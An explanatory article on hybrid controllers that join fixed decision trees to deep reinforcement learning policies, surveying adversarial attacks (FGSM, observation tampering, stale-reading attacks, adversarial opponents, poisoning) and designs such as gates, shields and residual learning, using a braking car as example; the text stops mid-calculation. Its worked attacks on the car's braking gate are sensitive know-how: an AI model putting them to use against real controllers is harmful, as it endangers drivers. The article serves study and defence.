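# Fixed decision trees combined with deep reinforcement learning: do the rules make a controller harder to manipulate?

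## Decision trees, learned policies and adversarial attacks

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly reads measurements and picks an action. Autopilots, thermostats and the software that balances a power grid are all controllers. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as rules or equations, but over the past decade or so they have also trained them with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its choices by trial and error. A hybrid controller combines a fixed decision tree with a learned policy. The tree is a set of nested if-then tests on the controller's inputs, ending in actions, and it does not change while the learned policy trains or runs. The learned policy is a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that maps observations to actions.

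Designers combine fixed decision trees with neural networks because a tree supplies knowledge that a network might need thousands of failures to learn, and because people can read it. Some designers also argue that the tree improves security. Small, deliberately chosen changes to its input can make a neural network act badly, and these designers expect an untrained rule to be harder to manipulate. Whether they are right depends on what the attacker can change and which part of the controller is in control during the attack.

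### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each step the world is in some *state* $s$, meaning everything about it that matters for what happens next. The controller receives an *observation*, which may be a partial or noisy reading of the state. It picks an *action* $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, and a scoring rule set by the designer yields a number, the *reward* $r$. A *policy* $\pi$ is whatever turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions. The *return* is the total reward over a run, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

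$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates state from observation in its general model. This separation is essential for security because many attackers cannot change the state and can only alter the observation.

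In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. Some algorithms, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), train the network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and a target, which is the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. The controller then takes the action with the highest estimate. Other algorithms, including TRPO, A3C and PPO, train the network to output action probabilities directly and adjust the weights to raise the expected return. Both families rely on the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the result. An attacker can also compute a gradient with respect to the network's inputs.

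### Where a decision tree comes from

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one input with a cutoff and sends the case left or right. Each leaf specifies an action. These comparisons divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and the action is the same everywhere in a box.

The simplest way to get a tree is to ask somebody who knows the task. Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, give a one-test example for the cart-pole problem, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright: if the cart is right of centre, move left, and otherwise move right. Useful expert trees can be very small. Theirs had as few as three nodes for cart-pole and ten for landing a simulated spacecraft. (They then turned the tree into a trainable network, so it did not stay fixed.)

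A tree can also come from data. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut et al. (1992) logged people's actions as they flew a simulated aircraft, used an induction program to build a decision tree from the log, and ran code derived from the tree as the autopilot. A later paper, *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples*, reports that the data came from three pilots, who each flew a simulated Cessna 150 along the same route thirty times. Induction programs of this kind look for the input and cutoff that best separate the recorded actions, split the data there, and repeat the process on each part. The tree is fixed once the designer stops refitting it.

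The remaining source is a trained neural network, which is copied into a tree in a process known as distillation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with an algorithm called VIPER. VIPER runs the task with the current tree and records what the network would have done in each state. It adds these answers to a growing dataset, fits a new tree and repeats the process. States where a wrong action would do more harm get more weight, in proportion to the difference between the state's value and the value of the worst available action. Trees of under 1,000 nodes played a version of the video game Pong perfectly, given positions and speeds instead of pixels. Distilled trees can get much larger. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), a tree with 50 inputs had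 about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20, too many for a person to realistically read through.

How a tree was made matters for the security argument, because a fixed tree can still be a product of learning. A distilled tree is fixed, but it imitates a network and can inherit that network's bad decisions. The claim that rules escape the weaknesses of learning therefore fits a tree written by a person much better than a frozen or distilled one.

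### A car that brakes by rule

The running example is a car that measures its gap to the car ahead, in metres, and its closing speed, the rate at which that gap is shrinking, in metres per second. The car brakes if the gap is under 10 m. If the gap is shrinking, the car also divides it by the closing speed to get the time to a collision if neither car changes speed, and brakes if that time is under 2 s. If neither condition is met, a neural network uses the same two measurements to choose whether to slow, hold speed or accelerate.

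At 30 m and a closing speed of 12 m/s the quotient is 2.5 s, so the network drives. At 30 m and 16 m/s it is just under 1.9 s, and the car brakes whatever the network would have preferred. The two tests together form the *gate*, the part of a hybrid controller that settles whether tree or network acts at a given step. (Strictly, a tree node compares a single input with a cutoff, so the car has to compute the quotient first and supply it as an extra input.)

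### What an attacker can change

In an *observation attack*, the attacker alters what the controller senses, usually within a size limit, without changing the environment itself. An example is adding 2 m to the car's gap reading. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explains that any loss comes from the agent choosing a poor action, since the physics and rewards have not changed.

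An *adversarial policy* is an opponent in the same environment that acts to bring the controller into situations it handles badly, without altering its sensor readings. For the car, this could be a driver in front who speeds up and slows down in a pattern that hardly ever occurred in training. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on controllers with learned world models, calls the interaction itself the attack surface. Retraining against such opponents does not always help. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), victims retrained on one map against three fixed adversarial agents never settled on a stable policy and also got worse at the normal task.

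In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the finished policy is faulty. If the fault appears only in response to a hidden trigger, it is called a backdoor. A hand-written tree is not trained, so it can't be attacked this way, but the neural network used with it can.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients through it. A *black-box* attacker lacks this information, but its access can vary widely. Some can watch the victim's actions. Others can practise in the environment where the victim trained and build a substitute network to attack in its place.

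### The fast gradient sign method

The standard first attack on a neural network is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The reasoning starts with a linear function, $f(x) = w^\top x$, and an attacker who may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice is to push every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which moves the output by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each push is tiny, but they all pull the same way, and with thousands of inputs the sum can be large. A neural network is not linear, but over short distances it is often close enough for the same trick to work:

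$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the true input, $\tilde{x}$ the altered one, $y$ the desired output, and $J$ the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from $y$. The method is called "fast" because computing the gradient takes one pass through the network.

In image classification, $y$ is the correct label, but a policy has no correct label for each observation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that the policy was already good and treated the action it rated highest as correct, so the attack pushes the network away from that action. DQN always takes the highest-valued action, so its output is flat almost everywhere and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted DQN's values into smooth probabilities, for the attack only. A decision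 tree's output is flat in the same way, so FGSM doesn't work on a tree directly, although attackers have other methods for trees.

Huang and colleagues ran the early demonstration on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies with DQN, TRPO and A3C, kept at most three of the best for each game and algorithm, and averaged the return over ten runs. The policies took as input the last four screens at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, each between 0 and 1. In many cases an attack with an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Policies from all three algorithms were vulnerable, and DQN's were generally the most vulnerable. A variant that concentrated the same total change in a few pixels reduced the return even more, and in Pong it could draw a fake ball below the real one.

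The black-box results showed that keeping a network's details secret protects it only partly. Perturbations computed on one network also worsened the performance of others trained for the same game, including networks trained with a different algorithm. The effect was smaller when the attacker knew less, but it remained substantial for most games.

Converting an image to ordinary 8-bit format erases a change of 0.001, because one step in that format is 1/255, or about 0.004. The results for the smallest perturbations therefore apply only to an attacker who can change the network's input after that conversion, not to one who can only alter the picture. Later work overcame this limitation.

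### Worst-case return

Results like these depend on the attack that the researchers happened to use. A definition that covers all attacks within a limit comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. For each true state $s$ they fix a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may show the controller. For the car, $B(s)$ might hold every pair of readings within 2 m and 1 m/s of the truth. An adversary $\nu$ is a function that picks one member of $B(s)$ for each $s$. The controller acts on $\nu(s)$, while the world moves on from $s$. Write $\tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ under adversary $\nu$. The worst-case return is the minimum over all permitted adversaries:

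$$\tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s) = \min_{\nu} \tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$$

It satisfies a recursive equation, with $R$ for the reward:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

Only the policy uses the false state $\hat{s}$, while the transition probabilities and the reward depend on the true state $s$. This set-up therefore differs from a game against an adversarial policy, in which the opponent's moves change $s$ itself.

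In an ordinary decision problem of this kind, some deterministic policy is always as good as any randomised one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this fails under observation attacks, where in some tasks a randomised policy beats every deterministic one. A fixed tree is deterministic, so in those tasks it cannot match the best randomised policy. Zhang and colleagues also show that the attacker's gain cannot exceed a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that a permitted false reading can cause. If a controller always picks one action, as a tree or DQN does, a false reading at any given state either leaves those probabilities unchanged or moves all the probability to a different action.

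Their experiments show that clean performance, meaning performance when nobody attacks, can be far better than the worst case. A DQN agent that won Pong with the maximum score of +21 fell to the minimum, −21, when each pixel could change by 1/255, a full step of the 8-bit scale, so an ordinary image file can carry the perturbation. A PPO agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earned about 3,168 without an attack. Random noise reduced this to 2,915, an attack guided by a value estimate to 1,799, and the strongest attack to 734. Testing with random noise alone would have made this agent look robust. Even the strongest attack tested gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because a better one may exist.

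Training an agent with an added penalty for changing its action within $B(s)$ can help. The Pong agent trained this way kept its score of +21 under the same attack. The Hopper agents scored between 1,224 and 1,403 under attack, which is better than 734 but still well under half of their clean scores.

### Attacks on learned policies in 2025 and 2026

The recent work below covers learned policies running alone, without a decision tree. It provides evidence of how vulnerable the learned half of a hybrid may be, but no direct evidence about the rules.

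Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey the literature from 2021 to 2025 and sort attacks by whether they alter the state space (in which they include observations), actions, rewards, or the model itself. Most published attacks target the state space. They also cite evidence that attacks built against one algorithm still work on others, as Huang and colleagues had found, and criticize the lack of a common measure for attacks on neural networks, which makes them hard to compare.

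FGSM treats each observation separately, but newer attacks span whole episodes. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to generate each perturbation based on the earlier ones and on how much reward it will make the victim lose later. On the Atari game Breakout, one of their test tasks, a DQN agent scored about 356 with no attack. The figures below are its scores under attack.

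| Attack on the DQN agent | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.3 | 118.3 |
| Transformer attack of He and colleagues | 6.6 | 28.3 |

The black-box attacker never saw the victim's network and trained a substitute in the clean environment. Its attack still did more harm than FGSM with full access to the victim's network.

Their results against defended policies matter more for judging claims of robustness. A DQN agent for Pong that had trained on attacked observations scored 17.9 without an attack, 16.1 under FGSM and −10.2 under the new attack. An agent trained with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues fell from 18.9 to −8.2 under the same attack. The two papers measure perturbation size differently, so this result does not contradict the earlier +21. These drops mean that a high score under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, including for a hybrid whose designers tried nothing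 stronger.

Learned policies vary in how fragile they are, however. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, attacked agents that read a short list of numbers, as the example car does. They scored each agent by its average return across several perturbation sizes, divided by its clean return, so that 1.0 means no loss. On a lunar-landing task with 8 inputs, the worst undefended score was 0.59. On a highway-driving task with 25 inputs, no undefended agent fell below 0.969, so the number of inputs evidently does not determine fragility by itself. The highway result is less reassuring than it looks, because none of the attacks planned ahead and one of the three agents scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, which suggests that its actions hardly depended on what it observed. Adding a defence can also make an agent perform worse. A detector that replaced suspicious readings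 with the last trusted one cut another highway agent's score to between 0.15 and 0.17, although the attacks alone had done it no harm.

The driving experiment closest to the example car used only genuine readings. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, attacked policies in the driving simulator CARLA by replacing either the camera image or the numerical readings with those from ten steps earlier. Their attacker saw the victim's actions but not its network, and learned when to attack and which input to delay. The collision rate of a PPO driver rose from 6.8% to 35.6%, and that of a driver trained with another algorithm, SAC, from 2.8% to 18.2%. When one randomly chosen input was delayed at random moments, the PPO driver's collision rate was only 4.0%, so the increase came from the attacker's timing. The attacker needed a lot of access, interfering about 24 times per episode on average in episodes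 of at most 50 steps.

A stale reading can also lie far outside any small set $B(s)$, so a guarantee for small errors would not cover it. Suppose the example car is 18 m from the car ahead and closing at 10 m/s. The quotient is 1.8 s, so the rule calls for braking. If the gap reading is one second old, it shows 28 m, the quotient is 2.8 s, and the gate gives control of the car to the network.

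## Ways of joining a fixed tree to a learned policy

In the example car, a gate decides at each step whether the tree or the network drives. Designers also let the tree restrict the network's actions, let either the tree or the network choose among several policies of the other kind, or have the network add a correction to a fixed controller's output. These four arrangements all operate while the controller runs, whereas in a warm start the tree shapes the training and may have no influence afterwards.

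The experiments below measured clean performance and did not test resistance to attack. What follows about attackers is reasoning from how each design works.

### A gate between tree and network

Write $o$ for the observation, $T$ for the tree, $\pi_\theta$ for the network and $g$ for the gate. The action is

$$a = \begin{cases} T(o) & \text{if } g(o) = 1 \\ \pi_\theta(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

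For the car, $g(o)$ is 1 when either braking test is met, and $T(o)$ is always "brake". Whichever part the gate selects has full control for that step.

*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar car. A learned policy handles smooth, energy-efficient driving and lane changes, while rule-based controllers prevent lane departures, short gaps and low times to collision. The switch between them can adjust its own settings during operation, so it is not fixed even if the rules are.

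A gate can also depend on the type of decision. Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, built a Monopoly player in which fixed rules decide whether to buy a property from the bank and whether to accept another player's trade offer. A network decides everything else, including which trades to propose and when to build houses. The two rule-governed decisions come up rarely, which makes them slow to learn, and simple rules handle them well. The player buys a property that completes a colour group if it can afford to, and buys any other property if it has $200 more than the price. It accepts a trade that gives it more complete groups. If their number stays the same, it accepts when

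$$(p_o + c_o) - (p_r + c_r) > 0$$

where $p_o$ and $c_o$ are the price of the property and the cash on offer, and $p_r$ and $c_r$ are the price and cash requested in return.

In 10,000 games against three rule-based opponents, the hybrid trained with PPO won 91.65%, while a network trained the same way but making every decision itself won 69.95%. With a variant of DQN, the hybrid won 76.91% and the network 47.41%. The hybrids and networks had trained against these same opponents, so the results do not show how the rules would perform against somebody trying to exploit them. The trade rule looks exploitable because, as published, it does not check whether a trade completes a colour group for the other player. That player could offer a slightly more expensive property in exchange for the one they need.

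Bonjour and colleagues removed the rule-governed actions from the network's options during training, so it learned only the remaining decisions, in games where the rules made the others. For the car, this would mean never training the network on gaps under 10 m. This saves training time, but it leaves the network unprepared if it ever gets control at that distance.

An attacker can fool the network in the states where it drives, without changing the gate's choice, or push a reading across one of the gate's cutoffs so that the wrong part takes over. The wrong part can be the tree, as when a false gap reading of 9 m makes the car brake on an empty road.

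### Masks and shields

In the second design, the network proposes an action and fixed rules determine whether the controller may take it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three methods. *Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the network chooses. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action if the network chooses an unsafe one. *Action projection* substitutes the closest safe action, which best suits numerical actions, such as an acceleration.

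A mask $m(o,a)$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. The controller multiplies the network's probabilities by the mask and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$\pi'(a|o) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|o)\, m(o,a)}{\sum_b \pi_\theta(b|o)\, m(o,b)}$$

Suppose the car's rules also forbid accelerating when the time to collision is under 3 s. If the gap is 30 m and closing at 12 m/s, the time to collision is 2.5 s, so the rule applies. The network might give "accelerate" a probability of 0.5, "hold" 0.3 and "slow" 0.2. The mask removes "accelerate" and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 for "hold" and 0.4 for "slow". A mask that leaves only one action has the same effect as a gate.

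*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the masked probabilities still yield a valid gradient for training. Masking also kept working as the number of invalid actions grew. With the common alternative, a negative reward for each invalid action, the agent sometimes struggled to find even its first reward.

#### Building a shield

A hand-written mask may forbid an action too late. Suppose full braking reduces the car's closing speed by 8 m/s every second and the car ahead keeps its speed. Braking from a closing speed of $v$ takes $v^2/16$ metres, while the 2-second rule starts braking when the gap is $2v$ metres. The rule brakes early enough at closing speeds up to 32 m/s. At 40 m/s, for example when a fast car approaches a stationary one, it starts braking at 80 m, but the car needs 100 m.

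In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) avoid this problem with a four-step method that computes the restrictions from a model.

1. The designer writes a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". Software converts this into an automaton, a machine with a finite set of states $Q$ that tracks whether a run has broken the specification.
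2. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. It is a second automaton, with states $Q_M$. Both automata read actions $a$ and labels $l$, which are coarse observations such as "level above 99 litres".
3. The method combines the two into a game with states $G = Q \times Q_M$. On each turn the environment picks a label and the controller picks an action, which together lead from state $g$ to state $\delta(g,l,a)$. The controller loses if the run ever breaks the specification while the environment is behaving as the abstraction allows.
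4. An algorithm finds the *winning region* $W$, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain how to compute the last step in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm starts with a list of unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment can force a move to a listed state whatever the controller does, and repeats this until no more can be added. The remaining states form $W$.

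A *preemptive* shield gives the network a list of every action that keeps the game inside $W$:

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}$$

A *post-posed* shield checks the action $a$ after the network chooses it, and replaces it only if $a$ would take the game outside $W$. The replacement is a safe action $a'$ chosen in advance.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Although the specification doesn't contain this limit, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

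Another experiment used a simulated car that had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. A DQN network received the car's position and heading and chose among eight directions. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels, and the shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

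Such a shield is not necessarily a decision tree. The tank's shield needs memory to track how long ago the valve moved, and a tree can use that time only if the designer supplies it as an input. A shield needs no memory, and a tree can represent it, when the specification concerns only the current situation and the current label also determines the state of the abstraction. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to explain which actions a shield allows and why it rules out others. In the paper's experiments, these trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

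#### Training behind a shield

A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the network but restricts the list of actions, while a post-posed shield makes the final choice itself. With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what the network should learn from a rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the network for the rejected action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Neither guarantees that the trained network will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the controller actually took, since otherwise the network learns a false connection between actions and results.

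If the reward for the shield's replacement action is credited to the rejected action, the network is not penalised for unsafe proposals in training and may make them routinely. This is a drawback if an attacker later gets past the shield. A car trained this way might propose accelerating towards an obstacle because the shield had always braked instead.

A strict shield can also reduce performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind with shields that blocked an action if the risk of a crash within 20 steps would exceed a threshold, even if the drone flew as safely as possible afterwards. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, the drone learned faster and received more reward than it did without a shield. With a threshold of zero, it took a long detour around a building and received less reward than with the other two thresholds.

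An attacker can cause something the specification forbids only by making the shield misjudge the situation and making the network propose a harmful action. Manipulating the network is enough to cause any harm that the specification doesn't cover. If the rules cover only collisions, for instance, a manipulated network can still make the car crawl or drive the wrong way. The game treats the environment as an opponent, so the guarantee also covers hostile drivers, provided that their moves fit the abstraction and the shield's readings are correct.

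### Choosing among several policies

In the third design, one part selects a policy and the selected policy chooses the action. Write $\sigma$ for the selector and $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ for the policies:

$$k = \sigma(o), \qquad a = \pi_k(o)$$

Either level can be the learned one. In the car, a network could choose among fixed scripts for "close up", "follow" and "drop back", or a fixed tree could use the speed limit to choose between a network trained for towns and one trained for motorways.

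In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) have a learned network direct scripted units. In their combat simulation, played on a board of 10 by 10 hexagons, each network, or manager, picks one of 49 objective areas for its three units. A unit outside its area attacks if an enemy is within range and otherwise moves towards the area. Inside the area, the unit follows a script that weighs the distance to enemies and cities. The manager picks a new area only after all its surviving units have arrived.

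The manager trained with the scripts in place, on a coarse 7-by-7 summary of the board. Against a fully scripted opponent, the hybrid averaged 490.0 points, a fully scripted player averaged −0.9, and a network controlling every unit directly averaged −603.4. The last figure is a weak benchmark because Black and Darken did not expect direct control to work on a board of this size, and all the networks were still improving when training stopped. The hybrid's results ranged from 13.3 to 692.1 across five training runs, and in every run it faced the opponent it had trained against.

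Here the scripts make the final decision about each move, so an attacker who fools the manager can send units to the wrong place but cannot make them break their scripts. The scripts also have a weakness, because units attack instead of moving whenever an enemy is in range. An opponent could use expendable units to hold some of them back, which would also delay the manager's next decision.

### Behaviour trees and tree search

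The units' script in Black and Darken's simulation is a *behaviour tree*, a structure that game developers and roboticists use to organise actions that take time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Deep Reinforcement Learning-behavior Tree for Intelligent Agents Design*, describe how it works. At regular intervals the root sends a signal, called a tick, down the tree. A condition node checks a fact and returns success or failure. An action node does something and returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one fails. A fallback node runs them in order until one succeeds. The example car looks like this as a behaviour tree:

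```
Fallback
    Sequence
        Condition: gap < 10 m, or time to collision < 2 s
        Action: brake
    Action: let the network drive
```

A decision tree outputs the action at the leaf it reaches and has no return values. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) proves that every decision tree has an equivalent behaviour tree. Its example is a robot that uses its battery level and the urgency of the task to decide whether to work or recharge.

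*Tree search* is a different technique, despite the similar name. Each time a Go program has to move, it builds a new tree of possible continuations, evaluates the positions they lead to and picks a move. The nodes are future positions rather than tests on inputs. Monte Carlo tree search builds the tree by simulating many continuations, concentrating on moves that have looked promising so far. AlphaGo used neural networks to guide this search and evaluate positions, so its tree depended on what the networks had learned. Such a program combines a tree with a network, but it is not a hybrid controller in the sense used here.

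Li and colleagues combine learned and fixed nodes in one behaviour tree. A learned action node replaces a whole branch and chooses actions directly. A learned composite node chooses the order in which its children run. Each network trains on its own part of the task while the rest of the tree runs. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) uses a similar mixture, in which a language model writes the behaviour tree and very small networks serve as some of its nodes.

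In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an agent had to save a victim, put out a fire and catch a criminal, and lost points if it went near the fire before fetching an extinguisher. A fixed sequence node enforced the order and PPO networks carried out the steps. With the same amount of training, this combination averaged 94.3 out of 100, against 71.3 for PPO alone and 84.8 for SAC alone. In a harder version with more victims, fires and extinguishers, the only positive score came from a mixed tree, which had 15 learned nodes and 9 fixed ones.

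In this design, the learned action nodes select the movements, so an attacker who fools one directly changes what the agent does. The fixed nodes still control the order of the steps, as long as the conditions they check are reported correctly. Using a learned composite node removes that protection too, because a network then determines the order.

### A learned correction to a fixed controller

The fourth design, *residual reinforcement learning*, adds the outputs of the two parts together:

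$$a = T(o) + f_\theta(o)$$

$T$ is the fixed controller and $f_\theta$ is a network that learns a correction. The actions have to be numbers, such as a motor command or an acceleration. The fixed part is usually an engineer's feedback formula, but a tree with a number at each leaf would also work. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, point out that the fixed part has no adjustable weights, so

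$$\nabla_\theta \big(T(o) + f_\theta(o)\big) = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(o)$$

Training therefore needs no gradient through $T$, and the sudden jumps in a tree's output do no harm.

From the network's point of view, the fixed controller is part of the environment. In place of the usual $p(s'|s,a)$, a network that adds a correction $f$ faces the altered probabilities

$$p_T(s'|s,f) = p(s'|s,\, T(s)+f)$$

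and any standard algorithm for numerical actions can learn in that altered world. Silver and colleagues set the network's last layer to zero at the start, so the combined controller initially behaves exactly like the fixed one. In some versions the network also receives the fixed controller's action as an input, as in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), where a human takes the place of the fixed controller.

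*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on a real robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. With the blocks aligned, the hand-designed controller and the combined one both succeeded in 20 of 20 trials. With the blocks tilted, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the combined one, after about three hours of training, succeeded in 15 of 20.

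Silver and colleagues' results bear more directly on whether fixed rules are robust, because they tested a hand-written controller with errors in its inputs. The controller used a hook to pull a block to a target, and it was almost perfect when its readings were exact. Random noise in the measured positions and angles of the block and hook cut its success rate to about 15%. Adding a learned correction, which also took the previous observation into account, raised the rate to about 80%, while a network learning from scratch made no progress. A deliberate attack could do more damage than this random noise.

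When the outputs of the fixed controller and the learned network are simply added, a large enough correction from the network overrides the controller. Johannink and colleagues added a constant error to a robot's commands in simulation, and the learned correction compensated for it. An attacker would need to fool only the network to cancel a correct command in the same way. If the tree commands an acceleration of −6 m/s² to brake the car and the network adds +6 m/s², the car does not brake.

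A designer can limit the correction to a range from $-c$ to $c$. With $c = 1$, the car in this example would still brake at −5 m/s² or harder. Limits like this reduce flexibility. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes one project that tried to keep the fixed controller's guarantees by allowing only a linear correction. The paper argues that this greatly restricts how good the final controller can become. Another project let the network alter the fixed controller's parameters, which weakened any safety guarantee the controller had provided.

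Designers can also put a shield after the sum. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) reports that in an earlier robot-arm system of this kind, the shield's activation rate reached about 70% on arms with many joints. In the paper's own design, the network sets the fixed controller's parameters within a permitted region instead of adding to the motor commands.

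### The four designs compared

| Design | Which part has the last word | What the network sees in training | What an attacker has to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The part that the gate selects | Mainly the states or decisions that the gate leaves to it, if the gate is on during training | The network in its own states, or the gate's inputs |
| Mask or shield | The network, within the permitted list, or the shield if it replaces actions | A restricted list of actions, or the results of replaced ones | The shield's inputs and the network for forbidden harms; the network alone for other harms |
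| Choice among policies | The selected policy | The scripts' results if it selects; its own subtask if it acts | The selector, to get the wrong policy, or the selected policy itself |
| Learned correction | Neither part, though an unlimited correction can override the fixed controller | A world in which the fixed controller is always acting | The network alone, if nothing limits the correction |

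## Using a decision tree to start off learning

In a warm start, the decision tree only gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. The finished controller may run without the tree or contain a version that training has changed. The experiments below show how well warm starts work and what remains of the rules after training. None of them included an attacker, so they don't show how the finished controllers perform under attack.

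### Why random behaviour is a slow start

An untrained network acts more or less at random and learns little until it happens to earn a reward. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right action and one wrong one. A wrong action sends the controller back to the start, and the only reward comes after 20 right actions in a row. A controller acting at random would succeed about once in a million tries ($2^{20}$), and each extra step would double the average number of tries needed.

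*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a lock of this kind to show that $\epsilon$-greedy, a common exploration method, can need exponentially more experience as a task gets longer. The method usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. As long as every estimate is zero, the estimates give no reason to prefer any action. Methods that seek out actions whose value is still uncertain avoid this problem in theory, but that uncertainty is hard to measure in a neural network.

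Random behaviour can also do damage. The example car would have many collisions before it learned to brake, and a tree with two braking tests could prevent most of them. The starting rules don't have to be very good. Silva and Gombolay built a cart-pole controller from a tree, and before training it never kept the pole up for more than about 80 of the 500 steps that count as solving the task. It still gave learning a starting point to improve on.

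### ProLoNets: turning the tree into a network

Silva and Gombolay's method converts a tree into a trainable network called a ProLoNet, short for "propositional logic net". Because a tree's flat output offers no gradient to train on, a ProLoNet replaces each test $n$ with a smooth one:

$$D_n = \sigma\big(\alpha(w_n^\top x - c_n)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $w_n$ contains a weight for each input, $c_n$ is the cutoff, and $D_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how true the test is. The factor $\alpha$ sets how sharp the test is. At $\alpha = 0$ every test gives 0.5, and at very large values the tests behave like ordinary if-then rules. Silva and Gombolay start with $\alpha = 1$ and let training adjust it.

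For the car's test "gap under 10 m", the weight on the gap is −1, the weight on the closing speed is 0 and the cutoff is −10, which gives $D = \sigma(\alpha(10 - \text{gap}))$. With $\alpha = 1$, $D$ is 0.88 at a gap of 8 m, 0.5 at 10 m and 0.12 at 12 m.

Each leaf $\ell_i$ holds a weight for every action, initially 1 for the action the expert recommends and 0 for the rest. The network computes the probability $z_i$ of reaching a leaf by multiplying the values along the path, using $D_n$ where the path follows the true branch of a test and $1 - D_n$ where it follows the false branch. The output is the weighted sum $\sum_i z_i \ell_i$.

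Silva and Gombolay work through their one-test cart-pole rule, which moves the cart back towards the centre. The cart's position is the first of four inputs, so $w = [1,0,0,0]$ and $c = 0$, and the leaves are $[1,0]$ for left and $[0,1]$ for right. For the input $x = [2,1,0,3]$, the test gives $D = \sigma(2) = 0.88$, and the output is

$$0.88\,[1,0] + 0.12\,[0,1] = [0.88,\ 0.12].$$

They read these numbers as the probabilities of moving left and right. However, their description of the method also calls for a final softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each output and divides by the total. With that step, the probability of moving left is

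$$\frac{e^{0.88}}{e^{0.88}+e^{0.12}} \approx 0.68,$$

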